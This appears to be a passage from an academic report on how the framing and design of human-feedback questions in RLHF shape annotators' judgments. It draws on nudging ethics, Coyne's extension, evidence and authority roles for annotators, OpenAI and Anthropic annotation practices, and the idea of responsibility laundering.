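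The wording of the third option is a separate problem. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the first two options mention killing and the third doesn't. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as killing them "indiscriminately", which sounds much worse. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had reworded the option so that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. In a later paper, Paulo and Bigman accept that "equal" treatment can mean different things and propose asking about impartiality instead.

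Awad and colleagues concede that their users had no way to ask for equality explicitly. They argue that someone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in every comparison, and that if millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after the main task, set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common setting was equality for sex and fitness, which fits Bigman and Gray's finding. The same was true for social status, although these users had tended to save higher-status people when forced to choose.

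Age is harder to settle. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people, while the slider users clearly favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier forced choices, which is itself a frame. But users who had moved the age slider also favoured the young, so the starting position can't be the whole explanation. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or draw out different parts of a set that people haven't yet made consistent. A voting system built on either set of answers would still give the car a definite rule about age, but the rules would differ.

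## When influence on answers makes a designer a co-author

A carmaker choosing between the Moral Machine's sliders and Bigman and Gray's three-option question would help decide how its cars treat children and elderly people. But helping to cause a result isn't enough to make someone responsible for its content, since the technician who keeps the survey online also helps cause it. The closest existing debate is about nudges, which are changes to a choice situation that predictably steer people without removing options or changing incentives much.

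### The inevitability argument

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging by arguing that nobody can avoid influencing people. A cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere, and customers take more of what they notice. Every layout steers them, so the manager should choose the one that leaves them better off by their own standards. Sunstein (2015) makes the same point about television in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*. People are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort.

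Sunstein and Thaler (2003) connect the argument to constructed preferences in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*. They write that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so defaults, framing and starting points will inevitably influence what they choose. But ill-formed preferences also make it harder to apply the standard of making people "better off by their own standards". In Cato Unbound, Thaler proposed a "Best Guess" policy of choosing the arrangement that people would probably pick for themselves if they had the time and expertise. If people have no prior preference and could reasonably form more than one, there may be no single choice to guess.

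The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch set out an influential objection to nudges in a 2010 article, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They agree that if shaping people's choices is unavoidable, it must be permissible. But they think that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where people would have chosen just as badly without a nudge. They are concerned with autonomy, meaning people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who starts a voluntary pension gives her employees an extra option. If she designs the plan around their known weaknesses so that they save more, she is also pushing them, and their savings partly reflect her tactics. In a passage quoted by Gingerich (2015), Hausman and Welch go further and say that, to the extent that nudges try to undermine this control,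 they are at first sight as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

In a related objection, Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2012 that a government isn't acting paternalistically if it decides that it shouldn't design choices to improve people's welfare, even though its forms and offices still influence people. By similar reasoning, an AI developer imposes her will on annotators if she picks an instruction for its effects, but merely influences them if she writes it without thinking about its effects.

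### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, accept part of this. They grant that paternalism is avoidable, because a cafeteria manager can arrange the food to maximise profit, and that nudging is avoidable, because she can move the desserts so far away that they are no longer easy to get. Nobody disputes that some influence is inevitable. They argue that a manager who can reliably predict the effects of the available layouts, including the existing one, can't avoid taking control of those effects.

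Carolyn is such a manager. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article about healthy eating and accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she had to pick some layout and knew roughly how each one would steer people. Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effect of only one layout. If he uses that layout, the customer has a stronger complaint, because Bill could have used one whose effects he didn't know.

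Both managers control the cafeteria, since either can move the food. Controlling the effects on customers also requires knowing what moving the food will do. Bill controls those effects only when he uses his one insight, so he can avoid doing so, but Carolyn controls them whatever she does.

Later in the story, protesters get Carolyn sacked, and her untrained replacements recreate almost the same layout by accident. James, who knows as much as she did, takes over and happily leaves everything where it is. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has exactly as much reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. Leaving a layout alone is also a choice for someone who can predict its effects, so the fact that nobody designed it doesn't count in its favour. Neither manager is at fault merely for choosing a layout, but both must answer for what it promotes.

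For this to apply, Carolyn needs only a good record of predicting which option a change will help most and which it will hinder most. She can make occasional mistakes, and she doesn't have to predict what any particular customer will choose for lunch. Similarly, a casino can arrange its rooms so that gamblers lose money over many plays, even if it doesn't know who will pull the next lever.

Ivanković and Moles also play down the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it. Suppose a manager gives the best spot to iron-enriched food, which is good for most customers but could badly harm anyone with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. She doesn't want to harm them, but she is accountable if she knows about the risk. Ivanković and Moles cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged foreseen harm as if it were intended. These experiments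 offer limited support, because people usually didn't judge foreseen benefits that way, as the two philosophers concede in a footnote, and because how people assign responsibility doesn't settle how they should.

One objection is that people can resist influence. For example, asking them for their reasons can reduce some framing effects. Ivanković and Moles reply with the example of Jeff, a student who reads the cafeteria's warning posters for several days and then gets busy with exams. The layout soon affects him again, because people have too little attention to examine every arrangement they meet. Another objection is that designed influence is stronger than accidental influence. It can be, but an accidental layout may tempt people towards dessert more strongly than a designed one steers them away.

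Critics could also try to remove the choice architect, either by barring experts from such jobs or by randomising the layout. Ivanković and Moles answer that knowledge of behaviour is spreading and that a ban on experts would be hard to monitor. Randomising is hard to imagine for a doctor explaining a diagnosis, and in a cafeteria it might produce the layout that harms people with haemochromatosis. Anyone who vetoed that layout would be acting as a choice architect. They concede that removing the architect is conceivable in some cases. The order of answers in annotation is one of the easiest, because software can shuffle two answers with little effort, though wording is harder to randomise.

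A bigger difficulty in applying the argument to AI is that few developers know as much as Carolyn. On Ivanković and Moles's account, a developer who knows nothing about the effects of her question has no control over them. She could therefore escape the customer's complaint by choosing not to find out what those effects are.

### Four conditions

A designer may be fully entitled to choose a question and still share responsibility for the content of the result. This makes co-authorship a separate issue from the main one in the nudging debate, which is whether people may arrange choices for others. The following four conditions for when a designer shares that responsibility are a proposal, not an established test.

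1. Her choice made a difference. Under another design, the collective outcome would have been different.
2. Alternatives were available. She could have used another design that served the purpose at a reasonable cost.
3. The effect was foreseeable. She knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, which outcomes her choice would favour.
4. She had discretion over content. It was up to her which qualities annotators would judge, or which considerations the question would bring to mind.

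A designer who meets all four conditions is a co-author along with the people who answered. Calling her a co-author isn't an accusation, since she may deserve credit for a good result. The conditions don't include intention because of cases like James's, where someone knowingly keeps an arrangement that others made by accident.

The designer's influence on the model's behaviour can be large or small. The sentence about busy users made the short Friday message win when annotators were closely divided, but not when the longer answer had a big lead. In the second case, under the simplified training formula used earlier, the model's rate of giving the short message would rise only from almost zero to about 5%.

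Suppose one designer preselects the short message, another slants the instructions towards it, and either step alone would have given it a majority. Removing only one of these steps would not have changed the winner, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither designer made a difference. In such cases we have to count the two choices together, and each designer shares responsibility if she could foresee what the other would do.

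Someone can have alternatives without having the discretion to choose among them. An assistant who pastes a client's instructions into annotation software could type something else, but the decision isn't hers. AI developers usually have wide discretion, and Coyne finds that their technical reports often justify design choices only partly or not at all.

### Testing the conditions

Suppose an English instruction asks which answer is more "considerate", and a translator's language has two common words for it, one closer to "kind" and the other closer to "tactful". If she picks "tactful", knowing that annotators will then mark down blunt but useful answers, she meets all four conditions for co-authoring that shift. She is a co-author only where the English leaves her a choice. She has no discretion if the client has told her which sense it means, and no alternative if her language has only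 one suitable word.

Suppose the law lets the drafter of a town's ballot question choose between the wordings "close Mill Street to cars" and "open Mill Street to pedestrians". If polls put support for the same plan at 47% under the first wording and 53% under the second, she helps to decide the result whichever she picks. If support is 70% and 76%, she affects only the margin. Druckman's experiments suggest that a long campaign could also shrink her influence, because it gives voters many chances to see the opposite wording.

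A designer who has compared two wordings is in Carolyn's position. If her pilot shows that the short message wins with the sentence about busy users and loses without it, she would be knowingly favouring the other message by deleting the sentence. Deleting it may still be the right choice, but she needs a better reason than that the original instructions didn't include it.

Another designer copies a vendor's template. If she knows its effects and could have edited it, she is in James's position, even though someone else wrote the words. The vendor's staff may be co-authors too if they could foresee how clients would use the template. If her contract forbids changes, the discretion belongs to whoever wrote the template and whoever agreed to those terms.

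### When ignorance is an excuse

A designer who never tested her wording can say she didn't know how it would affect people's answers. That excuses her if she had no reason to suspect an effect, or if finding out would have taken too much time or money, but not if she chose to skip a quick check that would have revealed it.

General ignorance is a weak excuse because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, behavioural scientists have been documenting such effects for sixty years. A developer who has read any of this work knows that her wording may matter, but she may not know in which direction, and that affects what she is responsible for. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets a bed is responsible for using a coin, but she did not choose which patient got it. A designer who picks a five-step scale over a six-step one without knowing which answers it favours is in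 a similar position.

Designers can tell which answers many instructions will favour just by reading them. OpenAI's researchers didn't need a pilot study to expect that rewarding epistemic humility would favour cautious answers. A designer who writes such an instruction can be a co-author of the answers without having tested its effect.

Where the direction isn't obvious, the number of judgments a designer needs to find it depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 45% to 57% at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about 270 judgments under each wording. The total of 540 is less than half a percent of the number NVIDIA collected for its dataset. To detect a shift of three points, she would need more than 4,000 under each wording. She can't test every combination of features, because ten features with two settings each give 1,024 possible designs.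 It is reasonable to expect her to test the features she has some reason to suspect, especially where answers are likely to be close and the model's behaviour matters a lot.

### Influencing people to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) influenced people's answers on purpose. Participants first learned the scoring of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then judged short clips from the game.

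An algorithm that learns from such judgments has to make an assumption about what people base them on. Suppose that in clip A the vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. A common assumption is that people favour the clip with the higher total, or partial return. The standard formula then gives a probability of σ(2), or 88%, that a person chooses A.

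Another assumption is that people favour the clip with less regret, which is the number of points the vehicle loses compared with the best possible play. If no other coins are within reach, clip A has a regret of 4, because the vehicle gains two points from coins but needs six extra moves to get back on course. Clip B has a regret of 0. The probability of choosing A is now σ(−4), or about 2%. An algorithm based on the wrong assumption will misinterpret people's answers, so the researchers tried to make the answers fit the algorithm's assumption.

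The study tested three interventions, each against a control group. The first showed participants each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. The second taught them to calculate one of the two and judge by it. The third changed only the question. Its control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the other participants read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

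| Intervention | People per group | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to use it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not statistically significant |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The control group's answers in that game already fitted regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

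Another experiment with the question added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points in a clip and where the vehicle ended up. The answers moved only slightly in that direction but significantly towards regret, which nobody had intended. A designer can therefore foresee that a new question will change answers and still be wrong about how. Anyone who now reuses the question in a similar game has less excuse for failing to expect the shift towards regret.

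In most of the comparisons, algorithms learned better from the influenced answers, inferring scores that more often led to near-perfect play. But teaching people to judge by partial return made the algorithms learn worse, even though the answers fit the assumption better. The researchers attribute this to a technical problem with inferring scores from partial returns. Making people conform to the formula therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, even in a game with known scoring.

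Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function, meaning the values those preferences come from. That is plausible for the game, where the scoring was fixed and everyone had learned it. But their analysis uses the game's scoring as each participant's reward function, so it doesn't measure whether the participants' own values stayed the same.

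The claim is harder to defend for chatbots. An annotator who has never weighed speed against tact has no complete reward function for the designer to leave unchanged, so the designer's question helps determine how she weighs them. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes a similar point about nudges. He considers Thaler and Sunstein's use of "purified" preferences as the standard of a correct choice inconsistent with the finding that people have no stable ranking. The researchers expect their methods to be useful for language models mainly in longer tasks, because current training mostly involves single answers, for which the different assumptions largely coincide.

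### Clarifying, training and manipulating

A designer clarifies a question when she helps annotators understand its existing meaning, for example by explaining that "helpful" means useful for the user's task. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, distinguish nudges that inform people from those that block a mental shortcut and those that trigger one. They see little ethical objection to informing. But the categories overlap. Shocking tobacco warnings, for example, both inform smokers and exploit mental shortcuts. Similarly, the reminder that some users are beginners is true, but it is likely to lead annotators to favour the safety warning, so a designer who sends it only to clarify can still be a co-author.

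When a designer trains annotators, she asks them to apply a standard they may not share. Examiners apply such a standard whenever they follow a marking scheme someone else wrote. This practice is honest as long as the annotators know whose standard they are applying and the developer doesn't later present the results as what people prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' teaching experiment can meet both conditions.

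Manipulation is harder to define. A clear case would be a company that preselects the longer answer, knowing that tired annotators will leave it selected, and then announces that people like long answers. The company gets the result it wants only because annotators don't pay attention, and it misleads everyone who relies on the announcement.

Checking whether annotators were thinking isn't enough to rule out manipulation. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges can be compatible with reasoning and still manipulate people, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. An annotator who reads "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" may reason carefully and answer correctly. If the developer then uses the answer as evidence of which path the annotator prefers overall, her reasoning has served a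 purpose she didn't know about.

A useful test is whether a designer would be willing to tell annotators what she chose and why. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, drawing on the philosopher Luc Bovens, distinguish telling people that a certain kind of nudge exists from telling them about each specific one. The test requires the second, because an annotator who knows that wording can affect answers still can't tell which words are affecting hers. The company with the preselected answer would be unwilling to disclose its choice, because its method would stop working. Disclosing some innocent designs would also change the answers, so the designer's reason for keeping quiet matters too.

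By this test, the altered questions in the delivery game were probably harmless, since the participants had learned the same objective that the researchers used to evaluate the results. The motive needs more scrutiny in other settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that developers may want answers that follow a particular preference model because it permits simpler algorithms or needs less data. This benefits the developer, but annotators who judge advice about religion or health might not accept it as a reason to change the question. The researchers also suggest collecting separate datasets based on different models. One would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and another that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Developers who do this can label each dataset with the question that produced it and avoid presenting either as people's whole view.

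### If every frame counts

Every question has a frame, but the four conditions rule out most designers as co-authors, including the designer of the form that asks for a date of birth. This answers the objection that the account makes co-authorship trivial by counting every pollster as a co-author of public opinion. If a designer's preferred answer wins by a wide margin under every reasonable wording, the designer made no difference to the winner. A designer who couldn't have foreseen the effect of a font fails the third condition.

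Many people will still qualify as co-authors when a result is close, and they may not know in advance which results will be close. Foreseeability has to depend on what a designer could have known beforehand, or hindsight would make her responsible for any small choice that happened to change the result. Co-authors' shares can also differ greatly. Someone whose reminder decides whether the safety warning gets 40% or 70% has had much more influence than a colleague whose layout moves it by one point.

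Annotators remain authors too, because they can have purposes of their own and designers don't fully control the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would be used to train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

### Representatives who shape opinion

A second objection is that there is nothing wrong with designers being co-authors. Politicians, parties and campaigners shape preferences all the time. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), the political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representatives help form the preferences they answer to. On her view, constituents don't start with a complete set of demands for their representative to pass on. If democracy can work this way, a developer's influence on annotators may be equally legitimate.

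Disch's argument counts against treating all influence as corruption, but she doesn't conclude that all influence is acceptable. She judges a system of representation partly by how far it encourages people to object to claims others make on their behalf. Annotation usually does badly by this standard. Voters hear rival descriptions of the same policy and can remove a representative, whereas annotators usually see one set of instructions, and most users never learn what the annotators were asked.

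The contrast isn't absolute. A well-funded party can drown out its rivals, and users who dislike one chatbot can often switch to another. But a developer doesn't learn from the switch that its question was slanted, and rival companies may ask similar questions. OpenAI's contractors could at least ask the researchers questions, but a contractor who thought the criterion itself was wrong had to take her objection to the people who had chosen it.

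## Whose judgment annotators are asked to express

Whether that contractor had a fair complaint depends on what OpenAI wanted from her. If it was paying her to apply its researchers' standards, the researchers could reasonably overrule her. They would have less right to overrule her if they wanted her knowledge, or her vote as a member of the public. Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority, and finds that developers rarely say which one they intend.

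### Three roles for an annotator

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a line from a popular song, and the line contains an offensive word. The chatbot quotes it in full. A company shows this answer to 100 annotators, and 60 of them call it offensive.

If their role is extension, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who see nothing wrong with quoting the song will conclude that 60 annotators made a mistake and will have no reason not to correct it.

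If annotators serve as a source of evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community thinks. Here the designers learn that about 60% of the community would object, provided that the annotators resemble the community. Ignoring this would be irrational, but the designers still decide what to do about it.

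If the annotators serve as an authority, their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. The designers should then change the chatbot even if they still think the 60 are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and doubts that a single annotator could have this authority. A group can have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by its verdict, which companies rarely do explicitly.

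Each role calls for a different pipeline. The last column of this table is an addition to Coyne's scheme.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check | How to combine | What makes a frame bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Agreement with the designers' labels or among annotators | Majority verdict | Annotators can't tell what the designers want |
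| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Whether the answer is true, given what they know | Agreement among annotators | Majority verdict | It makes a wrong answer more likely |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | Neither kind of agreement | The share giving each answer | It moves the share away from what the community thinks |
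| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to give the answer | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point | It steers the vote towards the designers' preferred result |

Agreement among annotators is a poor check on community views because communities disagree. A company that dropped the 40 annotators who didn't mind the song would discard part of what it wanted to measure.

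The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century why majority verdicts suit factual questions. If 11 annotators judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if a misleading question lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, and adding annotators will lower that further.

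Extension and authority can't be combined, because a company that selects people for agreeing with its staff removes the independence that would give them authority. Evidence and authority fit together better. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because the jurors were chosen at random. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, unless the designers simply want to follow the facts or the community.

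Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different qualities. Designers may decide for themselves whether their chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but they should consult knowledgeable people about medication doses and the community about offensive words. On a political controversy, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, they should give authority to a representative group. Someone must then decide how much each pipeline counts towards the final reward, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the same question of whose judgment to use.

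### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in 2022

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, largely because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" and, by proxy, OpenAI's. They list this as the second of several influences, which also include the preferences of the contractors and of the customers whose prompts they used. They add that they aren't claiming any of these groups is the right source of preferences, so they were admitting limits at least as much as describing a plan.

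The hiring process is better evidence that annotators were meant to extend the researchers' judgment. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared their answers with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7.

One part of the screening looks more like a search for evidence. The researchers asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Coyne considers this self-defeating in a pipeline built for extension. That seems too harsh, since the researchers may have wanted a model that recognises insults they would miss. But a candidate who spotted such an insult could have scored lower for it when the researchers compared her labels with their own.

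Coyne also criticises the instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because annotators can't tell whether to follow company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. The result may be a mixture of all three, which Coyne calls fragmentation. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation are clearer than that sentence suggests. They define each word with examples and explain when a much more helpful answer may be rated higher despite being slightly less truthful. In borderline cases, however, annotators are told to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This invites them to use their own taste in the cases that the researchers' definitions don't settle. If OpenAI wanted annotators to apply its own standards to these cases, it should have asked which output OpenAI would prefer.

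What was wrong with the instruction to reward epistemic humility also depends on the annotators' role. Under extension, instructions are supposed to push annotators towards the designers' view, so favouring cautious answers isn't a fault in itself. The instruction failed because the researchers thought the model hedged too much.

Anthropic took a different approach in the project that produced the HH-RLHF dataset. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreeing with the researchers. Agreement between workers and researchers, measured later, averaged about 63%, compared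 with 50% for guessing between two responses. The average worker might well have failed OpenAI's test, although the tasks were different. An agreement rate of 63% is a bad result if the workers' judgments are meant as an extension of the researchers' own, but it may not be if they are meant as evidence, because the researchers could be the ones who were wrong.

Coyne reads this project as evidence, and Bai and colleagues did hope to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But when they reviewed their workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They also said their goal was to test training techniques, so they may not have had a settled view on whose judgment the data represented.

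Although workers could interpret the words themselves, the researchers still influenced their judgments. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The data are therefore weak evidence about honesty, though they may be good evidence about what people like to read.

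The researchers also chose the direction of the question. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful of two responses. The direction mattered because the chosen response continued the conversation. Conversations in the harmlessness data therefore tended to get worse as they went on, while those in the helpfulness data tended to get better. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have people choose the better response.

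Coyne adds that Anthropic discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which would have made their judgments less independent. Bai and colleagues introduce the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and hear about problems, so the Slack discussions are a weaker example than the wording of the tasks.

### Who is the author in each role

Under extension, the designers are the main authors. They decide what counts as a good answer and correct annotators who disagree, so they can't later cite the annotators' choices as an independent source of the result. The annotators are responsible for working honestly and carefully.

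When annotators' judgments are used as evidence, the designers are responsible for the instrument that collects them. For factual questions they can test it, for example by checking whether a new wording leads annotators to misjudge doses that a pharmacist has already verified. Questions about a community's views are harder to test because the community may not have formed a view yet. Suppose a company asks whether it is offensive for a chatbot to imitate a user's dead grandmother. Many people have never thought about this, so if 60% say yes, the figure may partly reflect how the company described the imitation. Coyne considers the evidence role wrong for questions that neither facts nor community standards settle. The research on constructed preferences suggests that these include some questions that look like ordinary polling.

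If annotators are meant to have authority, designers' framing of the questions interferes with the mandate they claim to honour. A company that says the public will decide has promised not to decide itself. Coyne considers the objection that annotators can't have independent authority over the designers who employ them, and replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. Designers could likewise choose the values and the rule for combining answers, and then not interfere.

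But the designers' wording can influence the vote before they step back. Suppose a company asks a representative panel of 100 people to vote on whether its chatbot should give a type of political answer. Whatever the wording, 45 want to allow it and 40 want to block it, while the other 15 agree with whatever the question proposes. If the company asks whether the chatbot should be able to give the answer, 60 say yes and the company allows it. If it asks whether the chatbot should *not* be able to, 55 say yes and the company blocks it. The company follows the panel's vote both times, but whoever wrote the question determined the result.

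### What developers disclosed later

Outsiders can judge a company's claims about its annotators only if they know how it chose and instructed them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) looks for this information in documents about six families of models from five companies, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The survey asks ten questions about each family, such as who chose the objectives and how the company prepared its annotators, and grades each answer from 0 (nothing) to 4 (complete).

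Detailed documentation of this kind exists only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. Chalkidis found nothing on how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it used several data work platforms, which were responsible for engaging and managing the workers. In their most recent documents in the survey, OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain how they used human feedback in training, or whether they used it at all.

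The grades are one person's judgment. Secrecy is also only one possible reason for the decline. Chalkidis also mentions a shift of attention towards reasoning and the growing use of feedback from language models. NVIDIA's published guidelines show that some developers still disclosed a good deal in 2025.

In half of the cases, the documents don't say who chose the objectives. Chalkidis also sees attempts to offload some of the authority to choose them onto annotators, whose choices then represent the objectives, even though the companies' guidelines and training heavily shape those choices.

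### Responsibility laundering

Coyne calls it misattribution when a developer's public description of its pipeline contradicts itself or doesn't match the design. For example, a company might remove every annotator who disagreed with its staff, then say the public decided how its chatbot behaves. The danger is "responsibility laundering", in which the company appears to hand over some responsibility for harmful outputs while keeping most of it.

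The idea comes from *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019). They imagine a university department chair who wants to stop teaching phlogiston studies. She has the power to do this herself but wants to avoid the specialists' anger, so she appoints a committee of people she knows oppose the subject. When the specialists complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

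On their definition, a person launders her agency when all of the following are true.

1. She is morally responsible for some area, such as the curriculum.
2. She makes sure that another person, group or process helps to cause what happens there.
3. She presents this other party as having relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how far she caused the results herself.
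5. As a result, she fails to account properly for things she is responsible for.

The deception is wrong, but Rubel and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the specialists can no longer ask the chair for her real reasons. They contrast her with a chair who also expects a committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one because she believes the department should be governed democratically. This chair only has to explain why she formed a committee. The two chairs differ in more than motive. The democratic chair knows that *any* full committee would have a majority against phlogiston studies, so her choice of members doesn't decide the result. A designer is in the democratic chair's position if every reasonable question would produce the same answer, and closer to the first chair's if she picks the one question that produces the answer she wants.

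Their discussion of Uber is even closer to preference elicitation. Uber's app reminded drivers how near they were to an earnings goal, which encouraged them to keep working. It also forecast "surge" periods, when fares rise. Rubel and colleagues count the forecasts as laundering, but not the reminders, because Uber was open about those. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said of surge prices, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had defined what a surge was and used the prospect of one to get people to drive. A developer who says that its model merely reflects human preferences may be making a similar mistake, by presenting something it helped create as something it measured.

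Neither of the 2022 papers is a clear case of laundering. OpenAI's researchers named themselves as a source of the preferences, and Anthropic's researchers described their choices in enough detail for others to criticise those choices. A company would be laundering if it tried five questions, kept the one whose answers suited it and presented those answers as what users want.

It is less clear whether an honest mistake can count as agency laundering. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could target a category of users called "Jew hater", which an algorithm had built from people's profiles. Facebook said it had never intended its system to be used this way. Rubel and colleagues argue that Facebook laundered its agency even if it had only been negligent. By that reasoning, a press officer who writes "aligned with human preferences" without having seen the annotators'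 instructions could also help launder a company's agency. "Misattribution" seems a better word for this, since laundering suggests that somebody knows where the money came from.

### Many hands

One team may write the policy, another may build the interface, and a vendor may hire the annotators, though this report has so far treated "the designers" as one person. When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

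Suppose that 38% of annotators would choose a cautious answer over a direct one. A policy writer then adds a sentence about legal risks, an interface designer marks low-risk answers in green, and a vendor trains annotators on examples in which the cautious answer always wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, 38% corresponds to the cautious answer scoring about 0.5 below the direct one. If each change raises the cautious answer's score by 0.2, any one of them increases its share to 43%, any two to about 48%, and all three to 52%, a majority.

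Each person could have tested her own change and truthfully reported that the direct answer still won. If none of them knew about the other changes, each has some excuse under the four conditions for co-authorship, because she couldn't foresee the combined effect. The company has no such excuse, because it combined the changes and could have tested the finished design.

The rest of the responsibility depends on what each party controlled:

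- **Policy writers** usually have the most discretion over content, since they choose the criteria and say what to do when these conflict.
- **Interface designers** answer for the order, the scale and the defaults, unless someone else has specified these.
- **Data vendors** select, train and sometimes dismiss annotators. The difference between the two vendors' scores in NVIDIA's data may partly reflect training, so a company that never asks what its vendor tells annotators is skipping an easy check.
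- **Annotators** answer for their honesty and care, and for borderline choices that the instructions leave to them. They often can't foresee the effects. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors couldn't see the contexts in which a prompt or an output would appear.

These shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. Rubel and colleagues observe that we can learn little about how responsible Facebook was from the wrongs of the users who filled in racist categories. Likewise, a company is no less responsible because the vendor it hired was careless. Coyne thinks evidence and authority disperse responsibility to some degree, and that this may be a reason to prefer extension, which ensures that someone remains answerable for harm. But a company that gives a panel real authority over the answer can still be fully responsible for the question it asked.

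### Replacing annotators with written principles

A company can avoid some of these problems by employing fewer annotators, but it still has to frame the question. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people gave feedback only on helpfulness, and a language model compared responses for harmlessness. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) examines the wording of one question that Anthropic used. Anthropic asked the model which response was less harmful and told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say".

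Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that asking for the "less harmful" response permits harm, since both responses may be harmful, but that is true of any forced comparison, including those that people make. Their more serious objection is that the question's adjectives equate harmlessness with virtues such as politeness, and that these virtues can conflict. Suppose a user is about to mix bleach with ammonia. One response says only, "Stop, that gas can kill you." The other is warm and chatty, and mentions the gas only in its fourth sentence. The words "polite" and "friendly" favour the second response, although the first is more likely to prevent an injury. Those words were chosen by whoever wrote the question, not by an annotator, and the model applied them whenever it was given that version of the question.

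In Coyne's terms, writing the principles is extension, because designers put their own preferences into them. When the language model applies a principle, it supplies a kind of evidence, drawn from its training data, about what the words mean and how people use them. Coyne contrasts these specific principles with the criteria in ordinary RLHF, such as avoiding harm, which are supposedly too thin to contain any designer's preferences. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found a gap between reward models trained on helpfulness and on harmlessness, which suggests that even a one-word criterion is a choice about content. Written principles have the advantage that outsiders can point to the exact words they object to, if the company publishes them.

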